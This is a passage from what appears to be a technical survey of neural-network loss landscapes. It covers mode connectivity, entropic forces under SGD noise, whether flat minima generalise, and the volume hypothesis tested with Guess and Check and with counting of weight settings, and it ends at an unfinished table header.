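For each pair of models, they measured the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any part of the straight line between the two, and grouped models with small gaps between them. The two resulting clusters had almost the same average accuracy on ordinary held-out data, 84.4% and 83.9%. On the diagnostic test, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one, with 12 models, averaged 9.6%. Cluster membership predicted this difference much better than sharpness did.

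They based these clusters on held-out loss, but convexity gaps in the training loss were also strongly related to the diagnostic scores. So the training loss at points between two networks can contain information about how they generalise, even when their own training losses and sharpness do not. In a linear model this comparison is useless, because the barrier between any two exact fits is zero.

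Reordering units doesn't seem to explain the clusters. When Juneja and colleagues applied the matching method to the units within each attention head, the best ordering it found was the existing one. Longer training didn't move most models out of their cluster. In a second task, recognising paraphrased questions, models near the boundary sometimes moved to the better cluster, while those deep inside a cluster moved further in.

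Even so, the clusters are not strictly separate valleys, because curved paths with nearly constant loss joined the two kinds of model, as in the running example. Models along these paths often did badly on the diagnostic test. The pattern also varies between tasks and models. The paraphrase clusters differed by only about one point on their own diagnostic test, and in a grammar task one of 48 models stood apart. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. Plain distance in weight space also predicted the strategies well, so the barriers may not be the cause.

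### Why training stays at one end

SGD rarely moves far along low-loss paths, even though they are common. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) explain this by changes in curvature along the paths. They consider a valley with loss ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the bottom, x is the distance from the bottom and g(y) is the curvature across the valley. The loss is zero everywhere on the bottom, so without noise, weights on the bottom stay where they are.

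Now add random noise of strength T, which is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The noise keeps x away from zero, with a mean square of T/g(y). The average force along the valley is then −½T g′(y)/g(y), as if the weights were moving downhill on

½T log g(y).

The paper leaves out the ½, which doesn't affect the direction. This is the drift from the previous section with a different kind of noise. Here the noise is equally strong in all directions, whereas label noise is stronger in sharper directions, so the penalty there was the trace rather than a logarithm.

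Physicists call such a force entropic because it comes from noise and the amount of room available, not from a slope in the energy. It is weak in a single direction. If the curvature doubles between two points of the valley, the weights are only √2 times as likely to be near the flatter one. But the factors from different directions multiply, so if one point is 10% sharper in each of 1,000 directions, the weights are about 5 × 10²⁰ times as likely to be near the flatter point.

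Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect by training Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and connecting the trained networks with paths found by the method of Draxler and colleagues. The loss was often slightly lower along a path than at its ends, but the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace rose sharply away from the ends. They then started SGD from points inside a path, moving the weights back onto it after every 15 steps. The weights returned to the nearer end, even though the loss increased slightly on the way. They returned faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as the formula predicts.

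They also trained pairs of networks that shared the first k epochs (passes through the data) and then saw the data in different orders. The loss barrier on the straight line between the two final networks soon shrank as k increased, but the rise in curvature persisted for larger k. This suggests that loss barriers matter mainly early in training and that curvature matters later.

The noise in these experiments persists at the bottom of the valley because the cross-entropy never reaches zero and random cropping and flipping keep changing the images. With squared loss, it would vanish at an exact fit. A more serious limitation is that the paths depend on the search method, which may have missed flatter ones. SGD also left the path unless it was moved back, so the experiment measures the force along one path rather than the course of ordinary training.

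Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that rising curvature might also keep SGD away from minima that overfit. They did not test this, because all their minima came from ordinary training. In the running example, noise would push the weights away from (0, 1) and towards (2, 0) regardless of which was correct.

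## Whether flatter minima generalise better (2019 onwards)

Large steps and noise both tend to move a network's weights towards flatter minima. This helps only if flatter minima also have lower test error. In the two-weight example, whether they do depends on the true weights, which cannot be determined from a single training example. Flat minima provably generalise given more data and suitable assumptions, but under other assumptions some of them provably do not.

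### Comparisons of trained networks

The early evidence was mostly statistical. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common settings, and compared more than 40 quantities that might predict how well each network generalised. They reported surprising failures of some measures and promising results for others. Later papers often cite the study as evidence that flatness and generalisation are correlated.

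A measure that predicts generalisation well on average can still fail consistently in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested whether 24 measures derived from that study could predict if generalisation would improve or worsen, in many separate experimental settings on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every measure was always wrong in at least one setting. Some did much better on SVHN alone, where they were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings.

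*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) examined sharpness in newer models, including versions of sharpness that do not change when one rescales the layers. Flatter networks generalised better in some restricted comparisons, such as among ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one combination of image augmentations. The correlation disappeared across all the models together, and it was much weaker among vision transformers, even those trained with the same augmentations. The paper warns against claiming even a general correlation between flatness and generalisation, because the relationship depends on the data, the type of model and whether training starts from random or pretrained weights. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that many measures of generalisation are fragile.

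So there is no general law for a theorem to explain. The useful theorems are those that identify when flatness helps.

### Sparse and low-rank truths

Suppose the running example has four features and three training examples, (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), all with label 2. The exact fits are

β = (2 + c, −c, −c, c)

for any number c. In the diagonal network, the trace of the Hessian at the flattest form of β is 8 Σ|βᵢ|, because every feature now has a mean square of 1.

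| Exact fit β | Lowest trace, diagonal network | Test error, truth (2, 0, 0, 0) | Test error, truth (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 24 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is the flattest exact fit. The second is the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, which gradient descent on the linear model reaches from zero. The flattest fit is right if only one feature matters, whichever it is, and wrong if all four do. Choosing the flattest fit recovers the true weights here because they are sparse and, under the network's parameterisation, flatness favours sparse weights.

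*Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) proves similar results for matrices, with low rank in place of sparsity. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from limited measurements, using an overparameterised model that multiplies trained matrices together. Under standard statistical assumptions, the minima with the lowest trace recover the true matrix exactly. One case is a two-layer network with quadratic activations. Its output, Σₖ(bₖᵀx)² = xᵀBBᵀx, is linear in BBᵀ, so each training example is a measurement of that matrix. For matrix completion (filling in missing entries), the paper proves only a weaker form of recovery, although recovery appeared exact in experiments.

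### Smoothness in the input

Most networks do not reduce to a matrix problem. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, instead used a property that nearly all networks share: the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁. Let g be the gradient of the output f with respect to the product W₁x. By the chain rule,

∇f with respect to W₁ is gxᵀ, and ∇ₓf = W₁ᵀg.

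Both gradients contain g, so a network that is insensitive to changes in W₁ must also be insensitive to changes in its input, unless W₁ is large or x is small. At an exact fit under the squared loss, Tr(H) is (2/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², and averaging over the training examples gives

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ ‖W₁‖² Tr(H) / (2 minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²).

In their 2017 theorem, Wu, Zhu and E compared shifts of the input with shifts of the biases in a two-layer network. By contrast, the present bound holds at any depth and needs no biases. It must still depend on the size of W₁, because rescaling the layers changes the trace without changing the function.

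Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates and batch sizes. The solutions' sensitivity to the weights was strongly correlated with their sensitivity to the input, and both were lower with large learning rates and small batches.

The inequality controls the slope only at the training inputs, so a bound on test error needs more assumptions. Theirs has the form

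test error ≲ n^(1/k) δ² + εM²,

where the constants left out depend on the learning rate and batch size. It assumes that the k-th moment of SGD's distance from the minimum stays bounded, that all but a fraction ε of test inputs lie within δ of a training input, and that neither the network nor the true function exceeds M. The gradient with respect to the weights must also not grow too quickly near the solution.

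The assumption about distances rules out the ReLU network in the fourth section whose third unit was off at the only training input. That unit switches on only at inputs at least 0.7 away, where the bound does not apply unless δ is that large. But the assumption is very hard to satisfy in high dimensions. If the inputs fill a D-dimensional region, halving δ takes about 2^D times as many examples, or roughly 1,000 times as many for D = 10 and 10³⁰ for D = 100. The first term of the bound shrinks with more data only if k exceeds D/2. Ma and Ying therefore assume that the data lie close to surfaces of low dimension.

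Wu and Su avoided this problem for two-layer ReLU networks by showing that low sharpness limits the path norm, Σₖ|aₖ|‖bₖ‖, and that a small path norm guarantees a small gap between training and test error even when the input has many dimensions. Their hidden units have no biases, which is important.

### Noisy labels in one dimension

In one dimension, theorems also cover networks with biases, and training labels that contain errors. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, considered two-layer ReLU networks of any width, whose functions are straight lines joined at kinks. They measured complexity by ∫|f″(x)| dx, the sum of the absolute changes in slope at the kinks. For inputs between −M and M, with M at least 1, any solution at which gradient descent is stable with step size η satisfies

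∫ |f″(x)| q(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + M√(2R),

where the training loss R is half the mean squared error. The weight q(x) is largest in the middle of the data and falls to zero at the outermost inputs. Each hidden unit produces one kink and is on only to one side of it, so its weights affect the curvature only through the examples on that side. A kink near the edge may have very few examples on that side, so the curvature hardly restricts it.

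This bound makes it nearly impossible to fit noisy labels exactly with ordinary step sizes. If n equally spaced inputs have labels that are pure noise with standard deviation σ, neighbouring inputs are about 2M/n apart and their labels differ by about σ. An exact fit must therefore have slopes of order σn that change at almost every input, so the total change in slope is of order σn². Qiao and colleagues proved that the weighted total is usually of order σn² too. Every exact fit with a well-defined Hessian then has a sharpness of at least order σn², and gradient descent can settle at such a fit only if its step size is of order 1/n² or less.

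Every global minimum in this problem is sharp and overfits, so the solutions that generalise well are not global minima. Benign overfitting in linear models is different because many weak features absorb the noise harmlessly.

Away from the edges of the data, the gap between training and test error of a stable solution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. The error relative to the true function shrinks like n^(−4/5) if the weights also stay bounded, the true function does not bend too much for the chosen step size, and training reaches a loss no higher than the true function's loss on the noisy labels. This is the best possible rate for functions with a bounded total change in slope, and no kernel method can match it in the worst case. Qiao and colleagues did not prove that gradient descent meets the loss condition, but it did in their experiments. The error was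 U-shaped as a function of the step size, because the stable solutions overfit when steps are small and cannot bend enough when steps are too large.

### Arbitrarily flat solutions with logistic loss

The same network with logistic loss behaves quite differently. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, took n equally spaced inputs with any labels of ±1 and constructed a network that predicts γ times the label at each one, with almost straight lines in between. Its sharpness is at most of order

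(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

For 100 examples, this expression is about 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.00000003 at γ = 30. As in a linear model with logistic loss, the curvature shrinks as predictions become more confident. If some labels are wrong, the network fits them too, and the loss still becomes flatter as the network's confidence in those wrong labels grows.

The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues was that good minima can be sharp, which leaves open whether flat minima are always good. This construction shows that some are not, at least for logistic loss. Qiao and Wang also proved that flat solutions with bounded weights do not overfit. They proved too that if a flat solution's test loss approaches the best possible, it does so at a nearly optimal rate in the part of the input range between the outermost regions where the predicted class is uncertain.

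### Units that respond to few examples

With squared loss, the weak point of the one-dimensional theorem is the edge of the data. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, showed how much worse this becomes in higher dimensions. They assumed that inputs are uniformly distributed in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A hidden unit is then on beyond some flat boundary at distance t from the centre, and the weight that replaces q(x) is about

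(1 − t)^(d+2).

At t = 0.9, the weight is 0.001 in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten, so the flatness condition allows the unit a billion times more change in slope in ten dimensions. Most of the data are also near the surface, since 65% of a ten-dimensional ball lies more than 0.9 from its centre. One unit covers only a small cap of the ball, but the number of caps that fit without overlapping grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore stay flat while using many units that have large weights but each respond to only a few examples. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

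They proved that the gap between training and test error goes to zero for flat solutions as the number of training examples n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) in d dimensions. For solutions that minimise the loss with weight decay, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension, up to logarithmic factors. At these rates, halving the gap takes 16 times as many examples with weight decay. For flat solutions in the worst case, it takes about 45 times as many in ten dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as many in 100.

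Shattering also occurred in training. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a large step size of η = 0.9, the sharpness stayed near 2/η, and each unit was active on at most about 10% of the data. The mean squared error was 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1, because the network had fitted the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, all units stayed active and the error was 0.055.

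In a further experiment with one to five inputs, the number of examples ranged from 32 to 512. With five inputs, doubling the data reduced the error by only about 7% without weight decay, but by more than 29% with it. The theory covers only two-layer networks and data spread evenly through a ball, and real images are not distributed this way. But it shows that small weights and flat minima are different properties, and that small weights can be the better guarantee of generalisation.

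### Memorising at the lowest possible curvature

In the extreme case, every unit in the network responds to just one training example. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved that such a network can be as flat as any other that fits the training data exactly. Their network has two layers, ReLU activations and biases. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two.

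At an exact fit, let h be the vector of activations of the units that are on for example i, and a the vector of their output weights, so that aᵀh = yᵢ. The derivatives with respect to the output weights are h. Those with respect to the incoming weights and biases have a total squared length of ‖a‖²(‖xᵢ‖² + 1). Therefore

‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² = ‖a‖²(‖xᵢ‖² + 1) + ‖h‖² ≥ 2√(‖xᵢ‖² + 1) |yᵢ|.

The right-hand side depends only on the data. A network reaches this minimum whenever a and h have the right ratio of lengths and point in the same direction, or in opposite directions for a negative label. Reaching it does not depend on how many units are on, or on whether the same units are on for other examples.

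With d = 30, the lowest possible trace is 4√31, or about 22.3, and two very different networks reach it. One has four units, each of which is on for one of the four combinations of the first two inputs, and it classifies every input correctly. The other has a separate unit for every training example. Each example is a corner of a 30-dimensional cube, so a flat boundary can separate it from all the other corners, and its unit can be on for that input alone. This network outputs zero for any input it was not trained on, so after training on 100 examples it can classify only those 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

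Removing the biases is enough to change the result, because each unit's boundary must then pass through the centre of the cube, so no unit can be on at only one corner. Wen and colleagues proved that all the flattest exact fits then generalise, with a test error of order d/n up to logarithmic factors. The absence of biases also explains why Wu and Su could obtain a guarantee in high dimensions where Liang and colleagues found shattering.

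### Labels that depend on a few directions

The cube is an artificial data set. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) looked for a guarantee with more ordinary data. Their inputs are Gaussian with d entries, and the labels follow a multi-index model, meaning that they depend on the input only through a few fixed directions. The network has two layers, no biases and m hidden units with ReLU or a similar activation. The number of training examples n equals d, and m is at least n.

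To deal with rescaling, they compare each network in its flattest rescaled form. Take a ReLU unit with an incoming weight vector of length 1 and output weight a. Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the output weight by α changes the average squared gradient to about

½(a²d/α² + α²).

Its lowest value under rescaling is |a|√d, so the flattest rescaled version of the whole network has a trace proportional to √d Σₖ|aₖ|.

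The first result concerns networks whose incoming weights are nearly perpendicular to the directions that determine the label. Such a network can fit the training data but predicts badly on new data. Its units are unrelated to the labels, so its output weights have to be large. For ReLU networks of this kind, the trace of the Hessian is at least about √n times the lowest possible, however one rescales the weights.

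Their second result covers every exact fit in which the incoming weight vectors have length 1 and no output weight exceeds roughly a constant divided by m. It guarantees that these fits have a small test error, provided that a small network can represent the true function almost exactly and the labels have almost no noise. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, the standard deviation of the noise must be at most about 0.00007, up to a constant factor.

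For ReLU, a solution can be among the flattest without meeting this condition on the output weights, though Vardhan and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. One unit with output weight 1 gives the same Σₖ|aₖ| as 1,000 units with output weight 0.001 each. The single unit is just as flat but fails the condition, so the theorem does not cover all the flattest fits. In their experiments with a single relevant direction, the flattest solution generalised for every activation except ReLU.

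They also argue, incorrectly, that the memorising networks of Wen and colleagues are not a problem with Gaussian data, even if one adds biases. The memorising construction requires every training input to be a corner of the smallest convex region that contains them all. They say this is unlikely for n = d, but it is certain, because any d + 1 or fewer random points in d dimensions are all corners, just as three random points in a plane are always the corners of a triangle. With biases, the flattest exact fits therefore include memorising ones here too. The first result is still informative about one natural class of bad minima, but it does not show that flat minima are good in general.

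### Training that aims for flatness

Bad flat minima would matter less if training never found them. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for flat minima on purpose. At each step it moves a distance r uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original point:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇R(θₜ + r ∇R(θₜ)/‖∇R(θₜ)‖).

In *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2026), Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren show that such methods can fail even when the loss is convex. Their simplest example has 2ⁿ weights w₁, w₂, … and one extra weight w₀, and the whole weight vector has a length of at most 1. Each training example z is a random string of 2ⁿ zeros and ones, with loss

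½ max(0, √(Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ² + w₀²) − ρ)².

With n training examples, there is at least a 63% chance that some position contains a zero in all of them. Setting the corresponding weight to 1 and the others to zero gives a flat minimum, where the training loss is zero and stays at zero for any change to the weights of length up to ρ. But half of all new examples have a one in that position, and for them the loss is ½(1 − ρ)². Setting w₀ = ρ and the other weights to zero gives a sharp minimum, where the training loss rises as soon as w₀ increases, yet the loss is zero on every possible example. As with the hinge loss, a minimum's distance from the edge of the zero-loss region is a poor guide to how well it generalises.

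Schliserman and colleagues built a version of the problem in which a method that takes each gradient at the point of highest loss within distance r converges to a flat minimum that generalises badly. Its test loss after T steps is of order η²(r − ρ)²T and can stay well above zero however many training examples there are. In the same class of problems, ordinary gradient descent achieves a test loss of order 1/n with n examples. They also proved that SAM, which only approximates the point of highest loss, can converge to a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists. These are worst cases, and even the simplest needs over a billion weights for 30 training examples.

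Wen and colleagues tested SAM on much smaller networks, using 100 training examples of the cube problem with d = 30. They used batches of one example, because SAM with small steps then favours exact fits with a low trace. They also tried two simplified forms of normalisation. Their batch normalisation divides each unit's activation by its root mean square over the training set, and their layer normalisation divides the activations for each input by the length of the vector they form.

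| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest exact fits generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With batch normalisation | Yes, for sufficiently complete training data | Yes |
| With layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test accuracy was much lower and began to fall after 4,000 passes through the data. The result was the same with a smooth activation in place of ReLU.

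Batch normalisation prevents this by making memorisation sharp. If a unit is on for only one of 100 examples, dividing by its root mean square raises its activation on that example to 10, so a small change in its output weight has a large effect on the prediction. A unit that is on for a quarter of the examples, as in the correct four-unit network, has an activation of only 2. SAM found approximately that network. Its four largest units relied almost entirely on the first two inputs, with weights of about 12 to 19 on each and a combined weight of at most 0.03 on the other 28.

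The last row of the table is harder to explain. With layer normalisation, the flattest exact fits again include both a correct network and a memorising one, so a low trace does not favour either. SAM still generalised almost perfectly, even when Wen and colleagues fixed the size of the first layer's weights, which stopped training from lowering the trace simply by making those weights larger. Something other than flatness must have led SAM to the good solution, and they do not know what.

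## Whether good minima fill more of the parameter space (2019 onwards)

Curvature describes only the immediate surroundings of a minimum, and flat surroundings do not guarantee good predictions. In 2017, Wu, Zhu and E made a broader argument, that training finds good minima because these take up nearly all of weight space. Under a version of this claim, now called the volume hypothesis, the settings that generalise well fill most of the volume of parameter settings that fit the training data. If so, gradient descent itself contributes little to generalisation, because almost any way of finding an exact fit would find one that generalises well.

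The most direct test is an algorithm called Guess and Check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network fits the training data. It uses no gradients, so the biases of gradient descent can't affect the result, which depends only on the model, the data and the distribution of the random weights. The distribution matters because weight space is unbounded, so "most of the volume" is undefined until one chooses how much each region counts.

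### Guess and Check on a linear model

For a linear model, one can work out the result exactly. Suppose each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s², and only the draws that fit the data are kept. (An exact fit has probability zero, so strictly one accepts a small error and lets it shrink to zero.) In every draw that is kept, the part of the weights in the span of the training feature vectors must equal the minimum-norm solution. The null-space part is perpendicular to that span, and perpendicular parts of such a normal vector are independent, so keeping only the draws that fit does not change the distribution of the null-space part.

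In the two-weight example, the accepted draws are

θ = (0.4, 0.8) + z(2, −1)/√5,

where z is normal with mean zero and variance s². With d weights and n examples, the noise adds (d − n)s² to the expected test error, just as random starting weights do in gradient descent. Suppose s² is 1/d, so that an untrained model's predictions have variance 1. With 100 times as many weights as examples, the null-space noise then has variance 0.99. On new data, a random exact fit is nearly as erratic as a model that has seen no data at all.

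The loss does not make good exact fits more likely than bad ones, because the strip of low loss around the line of exact fits is equally thick everywhere. With s = 1, the share of accepted draws with a test error below 1 is 21% if the true weights are (2, 0) and 64% if they are (0, 1). The difference comes entirely from the normal distribution, which puts more probability near zero, and (0, 1) is closer to zero than (2, 0).

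For a linear model, gradient descent from random normal weights produces exactly the same distribution of solutions as guessing with weights drawn from the same distribution. Gradient descent has an advantage only because it can start at zero.

The diagonal network, with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², behaves differently. The smallest squared length of u and v together that represents β is |β₁| + |β₂|, so if the weights are normal with a small variance s², the density of β falls roughly like

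exp(−(|β₁| + |β₂|)/(2s²)).

With s = 0.3, this factor is about 260 times larger at (0, 1) than at (2, 0). Guess and Check would therefore mostly return solutions near (0, 1), the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. So volume can distinguish between the minima of a network. But the flattest exact fit in this network is (2, 0), so volume and curvature can favour different solutions.

### Measuring the room around a minimum

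Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, compared a ResNet-18 with 269,722 weights to a linear model with a similar number, which used pixel intensities and products of pairs of pixels as features. SGD fitted both to every CIFAR-10 training image, but the ResNet-18 reached 92% test accuracy and the linear model only 49%. They also trained another network, VGG13, with 13 different optimisers, and with each one it generalised far better than the linear model. They concluded that the shape of the loss matters more than the choice of optimiser.

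The comparison does not isolate the effect of volume, because the two models also had different features. With random convolutional filters as features, the linear model of Zhang and colleagues reached 83% on the same data set without a regulariser. The more relevant experiments compared good and bad minima of the same network. On SVHN, a ResNet-18 reached 97.1% test accuracy with ordinary training and 28.2% with poisoned training, although both runs fitted all the training images. On a small problem with data arranged in spirals, Huang and colleagues also started poisoned training from points along the path of an ordinary SGD run, and found bad minima close to all of these starting points. SGD must therefore avoid bad minima for some reason other than their distance.

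To estimate the volume around each minimum, they moved away from it in random directions φ and recorded the distance r(φ) at which the loss reached a cutoff. In n dimensions, the region within these distances has a volume equal to that of a ball of radius 1 times the average of r(φ)ⁿ. They call this region a basin, meaning a region of low loss rather than a basin of attraction. Using 3,000 directions per minimum, they estimated that the good minima on SVHN had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than the bad ones. In a network with 269,722 weights, a radius 9% larger in every direction is enough to produce such a ratio.

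This method can be wrong by a similarly large factor. An ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half with radius 1 and half with radius 100, has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But a line from its center in a random direction typically leaves the ellipsoid after a distance of about 1.4, because it has components along the short axes. The estimated volume is then about 850 orders of magnitude too small. The average would be correct with enough samples, but it depends on extremely rare directions that a few thousand samples will miss.

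Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, made three changes to the method. First, they sampled flat directions more often and corrected for this, using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores to tell roughly which directions are flat. Second, they replaced ordinary volume, which can be infinite, with the probability of the region under the distribution of starting weights. Third, they replaced the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a network's output probabilities have moved from those of the trained network. Their "local volume" is the probability that a random network falls in a region around the trained one where all networks behave almost identically.

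For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated this probability as one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 12 zeros for every weight. Local volume shrank during training. They also trained ordinary and poisoned versions of a network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and the poisoned one ended with the smaller volume. The difference appeared even when they measured volume using only clean training images, on which the two networks performed equally well. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of the training run, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps.

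Nobody knows how close such estimates come to the true volumes. Scherlis and Belrose show that their method is very unlikely to overestimate by much, so larger estimates are generally more accurate, but even these could be far too small. They prefer a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which volume determines how likely training is to end in one low-loss region rather than another, and the optimiser affects where it ends within that region. They doubt the strongest form, in which training amounts to drawing an exact fit at random.

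### Guessing against training

A local volume describes only one minimum, but the hypothesis is about all the exact fits together. Guess and Check tests the hypothesis directly. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) compared Guess and Check and another gradient-free method with SGD on very small training sets, and found similar test accuracies. They concluded that networks generalise mainly because of their loss landscapes, and that the implicit bias of SGD is secondary.

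The training sets had to be small because guessing quickly becomes impractical as they grow. A random assignment of two classes matches 16 labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 labels once in about four billion.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) attributed the similar accuracies of SGD and Guess and Check to SGD's starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that correctly classified 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8%. When they used the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check's accuracy hardly changed.

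The scale of the weights doesn't affect Guess and Check here, because multiplying a layer of this ReLU network by a positive number never changes the predicted class. With SGD, large weights produce large outputs, so the cross-entropy loss and its gradients are already close to zero once all 16 images are on the correct side of the decision boundary. Training then stalls with the boundary still close to some of the images.

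Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The better functions must therefore fill only a small part of the volume of exact fits, contrary to the hypothesis. Still, guessing reached about 83% test accuracy, far above the 50% expected by chance. In this experiment, the architecture accounts for that rise, and SGD with suitable starting weights accounts for the further improvement.

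Why should guessing beat chance at all? Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, give a condition under which it does. Suppose that the correct labels come from some "teacher" function, and that a random draw of the weights computes this function with probability p. A network with test error above ε fits n random training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). At least a share p of all draws fit the examples, because every copy of the teacher does. The chance that Guess and Check returns a network with test error above ε is therefore at most e^(−εn)/p. This is below δ once

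n ≥ (log 1/p + log 1/δ)/ε.

If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4,700 examples are enough to be 99% sure of a test error below 5%. The number of weights matters only through p, which can stay reasonably large when the teacher is much narrower than the network whose weights are guessed. In a linear model with continuous weights, p is zero because only one weight vector computes a given function, so the bound is useless. Like the bound that Wilson relies on, this guarantee depends on an assumption about the true function, in this case that random networks are not too unlikely to compute it.

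### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

The first proof that Guess and Check can do worse than gradient descent came in 2025. It concerns matrix factorisation, which recovers an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements by training a product of several matrices. The accuracy of Guess and Check falls to chance as the matrices become wider, but improves as more matrices are added.

A 2 × 2 matrix shows why. Suppose that all four entries are 1 and that the training data reveal three of them, M₁₁, M₁₂ and M₂₁. The model is a product of two trained matrices with k hidden units,

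Mᵢⱼ = (1/√k) Σₗ aᵢₗ bₗⱼ,

and the random weights are independent standard normals. With k = 1, the matrix always has rank one, so the missing entry must be M₁₂M₂₁/M₁₁ = 1, and every exact fit is correct. As k grows, each entry becomes a sum of many small independent terms, and the four entries approach independent normal variables with variance 1. The three known entries then carry no information about the fourth. Its expected squared error approaches 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from always answering zero.

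As in the linear calculation, fitting some entries leaves the rest as random as before, because in the limit a random wide product has the same distribution as a matrix with independent random entries. Gradient descent from small starting weights avoids this problem by favouring low rank, and so ends near the correct value even when k is large.

Depth has the opposite effect. In a long product of random 2 × 2 matrices, each additional factor typically halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger one. After ten factors the ratio is around one in a thousand, so the product is almost a rank-one matrix and the missing entry is again close to 1. This helps only if the true matrix has low rank. If the missing entry were −1, depth would concentrate Guess and Check's answers around the wrong value.

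Width need not be as harmful in a ReLU network. An infinitely wide random ReLU network is a Gaussian process whose outputs for similar inputs are correlated, so fitting the training examples still constrains the predictions near them. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the network improved the results of SGD but left those of Guess and Check about the same. Greater depth made Guess and Check worse, unlike in matrix factorisation, and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it. Peleg and Hein caution that this may hold only for very small training sets.

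### Counting networks instead of guessing them

Random guessing rarely finds an exact fit to a larger data set, but physicists have more efficient methods for estimating how many states of a system have a given energy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, treated the weights as particles and the training loss as their energy. They estimated the entropy, the logarithm of the volume, for each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the test performance with the most volume was usually at least as good as that of networks trained by SGD. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), an earlier study of small networks on a spiral problem, had found that typical exact fits were much more accurate than trained networks and became more accurate with depth.

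These results support the volume hypothesis and seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. But the advantage Yang and colleagues found was larger in narrow networks, and in one of their tasks it had disappeared at a width of 1,000.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples. They studied image classifiers in which every weight is either 1 or −1, so they could measure volume by counting weight settings. Their base network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. They set out to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

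They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through the settings that keeps a running estimate of g. At each step it proposes to flip a few weights, usually between three and nine, and computes the new accuracies A′ and Q′. It accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)).

It then multiplies its estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f greater than 1. The more often the walk visits a pair, the less likely it is to return, so it spreads out from common pairs to rare ones. Once it has visited all pairs about equally often, it replaces f with its square root and begins a new round. When f is almost 1, the estimates have settled. To save time, several walks covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally exchanged settings. The longest run took 645 hours.

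The number of parameter settings that fit every training example peaks at one test accuracy and falls steeply on either side. A setting chosen at random from them would therefore almost always have close to that accuracy. The table compares this accuracy with that of full-batch gradient descent for the base network on MNIST, where guessing among the ten digits gives about 10%.

| Training examples | Random exact fit | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
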